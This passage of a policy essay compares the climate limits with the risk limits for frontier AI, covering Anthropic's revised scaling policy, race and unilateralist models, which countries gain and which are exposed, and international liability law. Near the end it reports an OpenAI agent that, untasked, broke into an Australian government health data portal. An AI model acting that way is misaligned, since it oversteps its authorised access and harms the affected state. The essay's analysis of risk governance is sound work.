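Projected warming has fallen since the Paris Agreement, when it was 3–3.5°C, according to UNEP's 2025 assessment, as described in Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. Global emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 but have grown by only 0.8% a year since. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies have contributed, but the limits' effect on those policies is much harder to judge. Solar panels, for example, became cheap largely because of German subsidies and Chinese factories, both of which predate the agreement.

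The Netherlands provides the clearest evidence that a limit changed what a government did. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the state cut emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The figure came from the IPCC's estimate of the cuts developed countries had to make to keep warming below 2°C. The government closed a coal plant early and met the target, partly because the pandemic reduced emissions. Without an agreed limit, the campaigners who brought the case would have found it much harder to say how large a cut the state was obliged to make.

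Other critics think the 2°C limit allowed governments to call a harmful amount of warming a success and delay action, and that overshoot now gives them a second excuse. In *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), Climate Analytics criticizes UNEP's report for barely mentioning a fossil fuel phase-out. Climate Action Tracker finds that progress has essentially stalled for five years. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their annual emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others raised theirs by 7.2 billion.

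But there is little sign that any government emitted more because a limit existed. Emissions were growing faster before 2010, when states had not yet agreed on one. The more serious fault is that no rule requires states to cut emissions when warming passes 1.5°C, whereas the Trail smelter had to cut its emissions at once if gas readings were high and the wind was unfavourable. Climate change at least leaves time to notice the failure and partly reverse it, but a similar limit on AI might not if the first breach were a catastrophe.

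## Why companies and states accept more risk than the world would

Governments agreed to limit global warming to 1.5°C, though they are missing that limit. They have not agreed on a similar limit for frontier AI, so each developer sets its own and can change it. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, dropped a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards fell behind, because it no longer wanted to be bound by a limit that its rivals could ignore.

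### Anthropic's promise to pause

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". The policy set capability thresholds, such as the ability to significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use biological weapons, and required safeguards for each. If a model in training became as capable as one that required stronger security than Anthropic had, the company would stop training until that security was in place. In the worst case, it would withdraw a released model or delete its weights.

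Anthropic had already included an exception in a footnote. If a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangered the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

This exception became the main approach in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The company now separates the measures it plans to take whatever others do from those it recommends for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one, in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and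 this promise lasts only as long as its lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk and Anthropic can't yet do the same. The policy therefore requires no delay if a careless rival is close behind, which may be when the world is in the most danger. According to the policy's list of revisions, the company clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

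Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing these tests did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were out before they finished. Governments had been slow to act and had become more interested in competitiveness. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone, since the research organisation RAND thought that stopping the most capable state hackers would probably require help from national security agencies.

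The most important reason here is competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It conceded that this had not happened yet. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, warned in its *AI Safety Newsletter #69* of a cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, which gives companies a reason to loosen them further. In November it led a public statement against Anthropic, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published the day before the company first sold shares to the public. More than 1,000 people had signed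 within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. The signatories accuse the company of racing to build self-improving AI that it warns could escape human control, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Anthropic announced the February change and explained it on its website, so "quietly" is unfair to that change, but the charge of racing doesn't depend on the word. Some of the company's own staff think the danger is large. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher there, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)*.

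Other developers had also made their limits depend on their rivals. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Google DeepMind wrote in its framework of February 2025 that whether it adopted the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta, in a framework from the same month, reserved its strictest category for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. A model that only matched a rival's would not meet that definition. These companies compete, so any of them could loosen its limit because another had.

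### Shares of the gain and shares of the loss

A simple model shows how a gamble can be good for the actor that decides on it and bad for the world. Let B be an AI project's total benefit to everyone on Earth, and L the total loss if it ends in catastrophe, measured in the same units. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the expected loss is p × L, so the project is worthwhile for the world only if p is below B/L. This threshold is the globally optimal level of risk, the most that people would accept if they counted everyone's gains and losses. If the benefit is a thousandth of the loss, the world should accept a risk of up to one in a thousand.

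The actor that decides receives only a share of the benefit, b, and counts only a share of the loss, s. It compares b × B with p × s × L, so it accepts any probability up to

(b/s) × (B/L).

Suppose a country has 4% of the world's people, roughly the share of the United States, and counts only their losses. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that it takes 40% of the gain. Then b/s is 10, and the country tolerates ten times the globally optimal level of risk. If the world's limit is 0.1%, the country will accept 1%. At that level the country breaks even on average, but the world's expected loss is ten times its gain, and the entire net loss falls on people elsewhere. They face 96% of the loss for 60% of the gain, so they would accept only about 0.06%.

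Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker an externality. A government that ignored all foreigners, but whose people received exactly 4% of the gain, would still choose the world's limit, because it would ignore equal shares of the gain and the loss. The gap vanishes whenever b equals s. A country can therefore close it by sharing more of the gain or counting more of the loss, and a government that gave every person on Earth equal weight would have a b and an s of 100%. Closing the gap would not give people abroad a say, but it would remove the reason to expect the decision to be too risky for them.

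For states, b can be larger than their share of new wealth suggests. A country that leads in AI also gains an advantage over others, in weapons or in markets, at their expense. This transfer adds nothing to B, but the country still counts it in b. If the country in the example also gained an advantage worth another 40% of B at its neighbours' expense, it would tolerate 20 times the globally optimal level of risk.

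#### What a company can lose

The share of a loss that a company bears depends on liability. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, however large the damage. Anthropic's initial valuation was $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks. If one of its models caused a $30 trillion disaster and courts made it pay everything it had, its owners would bear 5% of the loss. If each life is valued at $1 million, far below the figure US regulators use, human extinction would be a loss of $8,000 trillion. The company's entire value is about 0.02% of that.

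Companies also receive only a small part of the benefit. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2% of the value of their innovations, with most of the rest going to consumers. If the company kept 2% of the benefit (b = 2%), it would accept only 0.4 times the globally optimal level of risk for the $30 trillion disaster, but more than 100 times the optimal level for extinction. It would accept the optimal level if the loss were about $75 trillion.

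This calculation assumes that victims everywhere could win in court and collect. The Trail farmers and the Marshall Islanders had trouble doing either. If a company expected to pay only a tenth of its value, the balance would fall to $7.5 trillion. Stricter liability would help with disasters a company can survive, but very little with the largest ones.

### When a rival would do it anyway

The analysis so far covers one actor with one project. An actor with rivals may count only the risk it adds to what its rivals would create anyway. Suppose one poorly guarded AI model on the market creates a 5% chance of an engineered pandemic, and each further model adds only 0.1 percentage points, since an attacker needs only one. With ten such models, the total is 5.9%. Each developer takes the other nine models as given and counts only the 0.1 points that its own adds. If the world's limit is 1%, all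 ten developers can call their own contribution acceptable even though the total is almost six times the limit.

Anthropic calls this reasoning "marginal risk analysis" and defines it as taking into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". One company may be unable to avoid those risks, but the companies posing them could, and they may be saying the same about Anthropic. Under the policy, if the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, must approve it. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model's risk is high in absolute terms. These checks make the reasoning public but don't prevent several companies from using it at the same time.

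Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He said the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). Companies competing on speed have reason to take risks because safety work can make them lose the lead, and also because they discount risks that rivals would take anyway.

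#### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out the best-known formal version in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team racing to build AI has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI either works or destroys everything, and the chance that it works equals the safety level the winner chose. Each team values its own victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

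If everyone knows everyone's skill, the leader can choose a safety level as high as its lead divided by e. If it chose a higher level, the runner-up would do better by cutting its own safety and overtaking. With a lead of 0.1 and complete enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. With the same lead and an e of 0.2, the chance is 50%. If e is 0.1 or less, the leader can be perfectly safe, because the runner-up would rather lose than take the extra risk. In this model, additional teams can increase the danger, and so can better information about one another's skill.

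These percentages come from a model that assumes a race with one decisive finish, a single winner, a fixed trade-off between safety and speed, and no regulator, so they are not forecasts. Real developers sell one AI system after another, several can prosper at once, and a dangerous product can drive customers away. The assumptions would become more realistic if AI sped up its own development, since a small lead could then grow quickly.

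*To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts, models a race with many rounds. Teams advance faster if they skip precautions, but they risk a setback, and they tend to copy strategies that have worked for others. When a team can reach dominance quickly, those that ignore safety win, and under some conditions this makes society worse off. When the race is long, forcing every team to take precautions can do more harm than good, because the lost progress outweighs the avoided setbacks. But a team in this model can recover from a setback, so the result is weak evidence about a catastrophe that ends the race for everyone.

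### One optimist is enough

Even actors who care equally about everyone on Earth can take too much risk if any one of them can act alone. Suppose ten developers are each deciding whether to publish the weights of a dangerous model. Publication would do more harm than good, but each developer independently has a 10% chance of concluding otherwise. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The most optimistic developer decides for all of them, and it is the one most likely to have overestimated the benefits or underestimated the harm.

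Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. They propose that each actor take into account that the others have held back, for instance by deferring to the majority. Without such a rule, each of the ten would have to cut its chance of going ahead to about 1% to keep the chance that at least one does at 10%.

The 65% figure assumes that the ten developers make mistakes independently. They read the same research and hire one another's staff, so they probably make many of the same mistakes, which brings the figure closer to 10%. Fewer than ten developers are also at the frontier. With four developers making independent mistakes, the figure would be 34%.

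Mistral, a French company that publishes its models' weights, told Axios that it was risky for a handful of companies to decide "what's safe for everyone else" (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). But giving every government a veto would make it too easy to block good projects. If each of 192 governments had a 1% chance of wrongly blocking a good project, there would be an 85% chance that at least one did. A rule that requires broad but not unanimous agreement balances these risks better than either extreme.

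### Accumulation over releases

In 2023 Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept in exchange for answers to humanity's greatest questions. In the model, his own parameter of 2% means that he values the benefit at one-fiftieth of the loss. Arthur Compton's limit for the first atomic bomb, three in a million, was almost 7,000 times stricter.

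Häggström warned that if the 2% is applied to each release instead of to the whole technology, extinction becomes more likely than not after 35 releases. To keep the total risk at 2%, each of 35 independent releases could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or one in 1,700. But no single release seems to break the limit. A developer considering the 35th can disregard the first 34 because they are already past, and if several companies take turns, none of them is responsible for the total risk.

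The total risk also depends on whether the releases' risks are independent. If the danger lies in one unknown fact about the technology, such as whether a standard training method produces models that deceive their makers, all 35 releases might be safe or unsafe together, and the total would stay near 2%. Surviving the early releases would also be some evidence that the later ones were safe, though weaker evidence when each new model can do things its predecessors could not. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months covering all its public models together, which is better than judging each release alone, but it has set no limit on the total risk over the years.

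### The case for going ahead

Delay can also lead to deaths. Amodei (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei runs Anthropic and has an interest in saying so, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. About 62 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to about six million deaths. With eight billion people alive, a one-year delay would then prevent more deaths than it caused only if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.08 percentage points. If AI would prevent every death, the delay would have to cut that chance by almost 0.8 points.

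Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate would find these thresholds low, since cutting a 10% risk by a tenth would pass both. They are high for someone who thinks the whole risk is one in a thousand, or that researchers would learn nothing from a year's delay. Counting future generations would make both thresholds much lower.

The value people place on extra income matters just as much. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, considered an AI that raises growth to 10% a year at a 1% yearly risk of extinction (*The A.I. Dilemma*, 2024). Under one common assumption about how quickly extra money loses its value, people would run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under another, in which money loses its value faster, they would stop after four or five years, at a total risk of about 4%. Longer lives justify more risk than higher incomes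 do, because extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra money.

But all of this concerns B/L, the level of risk that is best for everyone. If AI would save many lives, that level is higher than a pessimist thinks, but a country with a b/s of 10 will still accept ten times as much risk.

People who share a danger equally are equally careful only if they also share the reward equally. Defenders of the companies point out that developers and their families would die in the same catastrophe, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks developers are indifferent to extinction. But the country in the example counted the deaths of all its own citizens and still tolerated ten times too much risk. A founder who stands to gain a fortune and a place in history has more reason to risk his life than a farmer in Malawi does.

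#### Whether restraint by one developer backfires

Anthropic argues that it should stay at the front of AI development because a careful leader lowers the total risk. Suppose its system would carry a 2% chance of catastrophe and a careless rival's 10%, and that only the first system to arrive affects the outcome. If Anthropic drops out, the risk is 10%. If it stays in and has a 60% chance of arriving first, the risk is about 5%, so under these assumptions pausing alone would increase the risk.

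The conclusion depends on how the rival responds. If competition led the rival to cut corners until its risk passed 22%, the careful developer would do more harm by racing than by leaving. Pausing would also be the better choice if it persuaded the rival to slow down and reduce its risk to 4%. The argument holds only if the developer making it is the careful one, which every developer has an incentive to believe.

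Some evidence suggests that companies can push one another toward caution as well as toward risk. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its first one in 2023, so its presence probably raised standards for a time. When Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX replied favourably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that companies should police themselves and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made his proposal.

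On 30 November Anthropic, without waiting for an agreement, put off the main training run of its next model from November to January, and it will wait longer if its safeguards are not ready (Faisal, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, 2026). It will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help build later ones (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Its share price rose on the news (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). A company in a strong position can evidently withstand a lone six-week pause, but this does not show that it could withstand a year-long one. Anthropic can also end the delay whenever it likes, so rivals and governments can't plan around it as they could have around the old promise.

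Anthropic's new policy is better for the world than its old one if rivals would carry on whatever Anthropic did and Anthropic is much safer than they are. If rivals would slow down when Anthropic did, the policy gives up a chance to reduce the risk for everyone. In either case, the difference between b and s remains. A developer with no competitors, in a country that took most of the gain, would still accept more risk than the world should. The smelter at Trail was not in a race either, yet its fumes crossed the border for years and harmed farmers.

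## Which countries gain from frontier AI and which are exposed

Computing power is a poor measure of which countries benefit from AI, because someone in Japan or Malawi can use a model that runs on machines in Virginia. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and about three-quarters of its AI computing power, but this is weak evidence that it will gain more than its share from AI and therefore accept too much risk.

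### Four countries compared

Japan is a rich country without a frontier developer. Malawi is one of the poorest countries in the world.

| | United States | China | Japan | Malawi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power added since 2022 | 72% of world total | about 10% | small share | almost none |
| Leading developers | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot | none | none |
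| Money going into AI | $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 | $12.4 billion of private investment in 2025 | over ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) of public support for AI and chips promised by 2030 | very little |
| People using AI | 33.0% of working-age people | 36.5% of the population | 24.7% of working-age people | probably under 10% |

The American and Chinese computing shares come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs and production records to estimate where AI chips end up. The American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the computing power, because many of its chips are weaker. China's total is uncertain because Epoch AI thinks smuggled chips could make up roughly a third of it. Japan is among the countries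 outside the United States, China and the European Union, which together have 5% of frontier computing, according to a chart in MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026).

The location of a chip doesn't show who controls it. Epoch AI estimated that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, some of it abroad. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) therefore counts the activities of a country's firms separately from the activities on its soil. Swiss firms hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but work in Switzerland accounts for only one. Vietnamese firms hold one position, while work in Vietnam accounts for four. Japan also gains in ways that a count of its data centres would miss. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, owned about 11% of OpenAI at the end of 2025, and other Japanese firms sell chemicals and machinery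 to chip factories.

The investment figures for the United States and China come from *US vs China*, which credits Stanford's AI Index. They leave out government money and what companies spend from their own revenue, so the American lead of 23 to one is probably too large. They also leave out most of the spending on new computing capacity. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace expects the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing this year, more than 50 times Malawi's annual output. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. Several of the Chinese firms release their best models for free, so revenue understates how much people use them.

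The American and Japanese usage figures are Microsoft's estimates for the second quarter of 2026, as reported in IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Microsoft uses activity on its own platforms to estimate how many people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product that quarter. A person who asked one question counts the same as a programmer who runs AI agents all day. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) warns that the data omit AI built into other software and that coverage is poor in parts of China. The Chinese figure in the table is from the country's official internet registry, which counted 515 million users in June 2025. The registry uses a different method from Microsoft's, so its figure doesn't show that Chinese people use AI more than Americans do.

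Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* puts AI use below 10% in some of the poorest countries. It names Malawi as a country where use is low even for its income and internet access, and links this to the shortage of digital text in local languages. Malawi's figure is the least certain, because Microsoft gives countries with too little data a regional average.

### How far the benefits spread

Microsoft's worldwide figure of 18.8% amounts to about a billion users, about 7% of them American. William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create, which suggests that a country's gain depends much more on its users than on its owners. If AI follows that pattern and every user gains equally, the United States gets about 9% of the benefit, even if Americans keep all of the innovators' share. That is roughly twice its share of the world's population, compared with ten times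 in the earlier example.

But users do not gain equally. A programmer in California whose agent finishes a day's work in an hour gains much more than a student who asks a free chatbot for help with an essay. If the average American user gains five times as much as the average user elsewhere, the American share of the benefit rises to about 30%, seven times the country's share of world population. Malawi has about 0.27% of the world's people but at most about 0.12% of AI users, because fewer than 10% of its adults use AI. Whether users gain equally or Americans gain five times as much, Americans get more of the benefit than their share of the population and Malawians get less.

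Falling prices are making AI more accessible to poorer countries. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of performance falls about 13-fold a year. Anyone with a suitable computer can also run an open-weight model without paying its developer. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* argues that poorer countries can gain most by adapting cheap, specialised models to local languages and needs, which doesn't require a frontier developer at home.

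But cheap models are little use to people without electricity, and only about 15% of people in Malawi have it. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put AI use at 27.5% in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South, but only 48.2% of people in the South had basic digital skills, compared with 70.1% in the North. Among people with those skills, about 39% used AI in the North and 32% in the South. Most of the gap therefore comes from a lack of power lines, internet connections and schooling, which AI companies don't provide.

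Medical discoveries can help people who never use AI, though often late. Effective combinations of HIV drugs came into use in rich countries in 1996, at more than $10,000 a year per patient. Malawi began providing them free in 2004, after prices had collapsed. The drugs have saved a great many lives there, but hundreds of thousands of Malawians died during those eight years. Pandemics travel faster; Covid-19 reached Malawi about three months after the first reports from Wuhan.

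Profits and tax revenue from AI are spread across countries much less widely than its use. Companies pay most of their profit tax where they have their headquarters or book their profits, not where their users live. A 2021 international plan would have let customers' countries tax a quarter of the largest multinationals' profits above a 10% margin, but it has never come into force, and President Trump renounced it in January 2025. Foreigners can buy shares in AI companies, but this helps countries with large pension funds, such as Japan, more than poor countries such as Malawi. Countries also can't easily gain by selling computing power. Lokshin (2026) compared 85 countries in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* and found that production costs differ by only 12–20%, because everyone pays world prices for the hardware. Modest worries about a country's laws or politics are enough to cancel the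 advantage of cheap electricity.

### Who would be hurt most

Japan's experience this autumn shows that a country can suffer AI-assisted attacks without having a frontier developer. In the first 16 days of October, its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about eight times the spring's daily rate. AI probably played a part in many of these breaches, but the count doesn't show how many, how much damage they did, or which country's models the attackers used. Attackers also targeted the countries that build the models. On 5 December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure worldwide, Newsweek reported.

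Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). That is more reassuring for a bank with a large security team than for a ministry with two technicians and old software. In February 2024 Malawi's president told parliament that hackers had broken into the passport system and demanded a ransom. The country had stopped issuing passports for weeks. But Malawi would lose less from a long power cut than Tokyo, where lifts, hospitals and water pumps all need electricity. It would suffer more from the indirect effects, since it imports its fuel and much of its fertiliser and medicine.

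How badly a pandemic hurts a country depends heavily on its access to vaccines and treatment. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a Covid-19 vaccine, compared with about three-quarters in rich ones. But wealth and preparation did not guarantee safety. The United States ranked first for pandemic readiness in the 2019 Global Health Security Index, and Covid-19 then killed more than a million Americans. Malawi's very young population protected it from a disease that mostly killed the old. An engineered virus might kill the young as well, and then Malawi's lack of intensive care would matter far more.

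Poorer countries also find it harder to check the models they depend on. Japan set up an AI safety institute in 2024 to study and test models. When an international network of such institutes began work that November, Kenya was the only African member. A health ministry without its own testers has to rely on reports from the developer or a foreign government. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, patients may have a claim against the local firm, but it is unsettled whether the American developer is also responsible. The UN's scientific panel on AI warned in July that many countries could come to depend on foreign technology they have little influence over (GMX, *UN warns that rapid AI development could worsen global inequality*, 2026).

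These differences between countries would not matter in a human extinction, because everyone's chance of dying in it is the chance that it happens. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an AI-assisted pandemic that kills 0.5% of people in a country with good hospitals and 2% in one without. The risk of dying in it is one in 20,000 in the first country and one in 5,000 in the second. A 0.1% chance of extinction gives everyone in both countries a risk of one in 1,000.

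Even if everyone died, some people would lose more years of life than others. The median Malawian is about 18 and can expect roughly 50 more years, while the median Japanese is about 49 and can expect fewer than 40. If some people survived, the chances of dying would also be unequal. A disaster that killed nine people in ten would probably be easier to survive on a remote island that grows its own food than in a crowded city that imports it.

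### Funds, profits and liability pools

At the Delhi summit, António Guterres also called for a global fund of $3 billion to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power. That is less than 0.5% of what Carnegie expects the big American companies to spend on computing this year. The fund could still do a lot of good in countries that start with almost nothing, but it would barely change who gains from frontier AI.

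Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a much larger transfer in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). AI companies would promise to give away part of any enormous profits. In one illustrative schedule, a company would give 1% of its profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of those between 1% and 10%. World output is now about $120 trillion, so a company with a yearly profit of $2 trillion would owe about $171 billion, or $21 for every person alive. A company with a profit of $100 billion would owe nothing. The main reason to ask for these promises early is that companies give up little by making them while such profits seem remote. But people would face the risk for years before they received any money, and would receive none if the technology ended in disaster.

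A liability pool would pay victims after a disaster, whichever company caused it. The American nuclear industry already has one. If a reactor accident costs more than its owner's insurance covers, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. A similar pool for AI would give developers a financial reason to watch one another's safety. Tran sees such schemes as possible models for AI, but points out that states often have to cover losses beyond the insurers' limits. Using taxpayers' money to underwrite private companies' risks is hard to justify when the public benefit is less clear than that of vaccines or electricity.

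A compensation pool's formula can also set lower payments for people in poorer countries. During the Covid-19 pandemic, an international scheme for people injured by vaccines in 92 poorer countries based its payments on 12 times national income per head. A family in Malawi would have received about $7,000 for a death. The scheme paid without a court case, which was an advantage for people who could never have sued a foreign manufacturer. But if an AI fund used the same formula, companies would pay least for deaths in the poorest countries.

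### Sharing under export controls

The United States wants to sell its AI abroad but keep advanced computing out of China. A January 2025 rule would have limited chip exports to about 150 countries, including Malawi, while largely sparing close allies such as Japan. The Trump administration withdrew it before it took effect. Since 19 November 2026, another rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had rented these chips abroad because they could not import them.

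The rule may affect people far outside China. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, a Chinese developer that publishes its model weights, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing. A Malawian company that builds on free Chinese models would then wait longer for better ones. But attackers use open models too, and a slower Chinese developer puts less pressure on its American rivals to cut corners on safety. The rule could therefore reduce both the spread of AI's benefits and the risk. It also gives the US government more say over what data centres in third countries may do.

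Chips would be hard to share even without export controls. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) describes chip production as a limit on how fast AI computing can grow this year, so a chip that goes to a public data centre in Africa is one that an American company can't have. Access to a finished model is easier to share, but the developer or its government can withdraw it. OpenAI and Anthropic already refuse to serve China.

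### Whether payment can replace consent

In a 1972 law article, Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished two ways of protecting what people own. Under a property rule, nobody may take a thing without paying a price its owner accepts. Under a liability rule, someone may take or damage it if they pay a price set by a court or government. A liability pool is a liability rule in this sense, because the developer goes ahead and people abroad receive money whether or not they would have agreed.

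Liability rules make sense when bargaining is impossible. Drivers can't ask every pedestrian for permission, so they carry insurance. AI developers can't negotiate with eight billion people either, which is the best argument for compensating people instead of getting their consent. But pedestrians vote for the legislature that writes traffic laws and sets insurance requirements, while Malawians have no vote on American or Chinese AI laws. Other people would decide both how much risk Malawians bear and how much compensation they receive.

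The price put on this risk could be insultingly low in poor countries. US regulators value preventing a death at about $13 million, roughly 150 times American income per head. By that standard, avoiding a one-in-a-thousand risk of death is worth about $13,000 for an American and, at the same ratio to income, about $90 for a Malawian. Economists justify the difference on the grounds that poorer people can afford to spend less on safety. But pricing risk this way would make it cheapest to endanger the people who have gained least from AI.

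The Marshall Islanders received too little money, and only after the nuclear tests. A fund that paid in advance would avoid that problem, but would not let anyone refuse the offer. Payment comes closer to consent if governments can stop or change the project by rejecting it, perhaps by voting in groups so that no single country has a veto. They could then bargain over the risk itself, for instance by demanding stricter safeguards or vaccine stockpiles instead of cash. A poor country's government might still accept money that never reaches its farmers.

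## Could a state bring a claim today over AI built abroad?

No fund pays people abroad for the risk from frontier AI, so a government that objects to the risk has to rely on existing law. Australia had reason to consider this in 2026. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that in June an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Portal, a government health data site, and reached non-public files. It may have been the first time an AI agent hacked a government website, according to *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (CNA, 2026). The public learned of it in September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it (*OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, ABC News, 2026).

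Suppose Australia, which has no frontier developer, took the United States to the International Court of Justice with two complaints. The first is that the US government failed to stop a company on its soil from letting an agent break into the portal. The second is that the United States already wrongs Australia by letting companies build AI that could cause a catastrophe, even though none has happened yet.

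### A duty to control companies at home

Nobody had told the agent to attack the portal. OpenAI called the attack "misaligned model activity", according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (2026). One state can violate another's sovereignty by intruding on its territory or interfering with its government's functions, although some governments deny that respecting sovereignty is a separate rule. But OpenAI is a private company, and international law does not normally treat a private company's acts as acts of a state. The sovereignty argument would be stronger if a government's defensive AI system attacked another country without its operators' knowledge.

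Australia would therefore have to rely on due diligence, and the United States once won a large claim on that basis. During the American Civil War, a private British shipyard built the warship *Alabama* for the Confederacy, which used it to destroy dozens of Union merchant ships. In 1872 arbitrators in Geneva found that Britain should have stopped the *Alabama* and awarded the United States $15.5 million for damage by British-built raiders. They held that a government must take care "in exact proportion to the risks", and rejected Britain's excuse that its laws gave it too little power to act. The US government could expect the same answer if it argued that Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. But Britain had agreed by treaty to the arbitration and to the rules the arbitrators applied.

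Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says that international law "arguably" requires states to take care over AI agents developed or deployed on their territory. The duty would cover both malfunction and misuse, and harm to foreign governments, companies and individuals.

The US government would reply that the International Law Commission's articles cover only physical consequences and that reading files has none. Australia could answer that this limit is in the Commission's draft but not in customary law. The Corfu Channel judgment covers any act that violates other states' rights. Beatrice Walton, an American lawyer, argued in 2017 that the law on cross-border harm could make states liable for cyberattacks too small to count as armed force. But the United States said in a 2021 statement on cyberspace that it had not found enough state practice to establish a general duty of due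 diligence. Many European governments think the duty exists.

The requirement of physical consequences is a serious obstacle to the complaint about the portal but a much smaller one to the complaint about catastrophe. A pandemic is a physical consequence, although the United States could still object that an attacker chose to start it.

### Precaution as a rule or a guide

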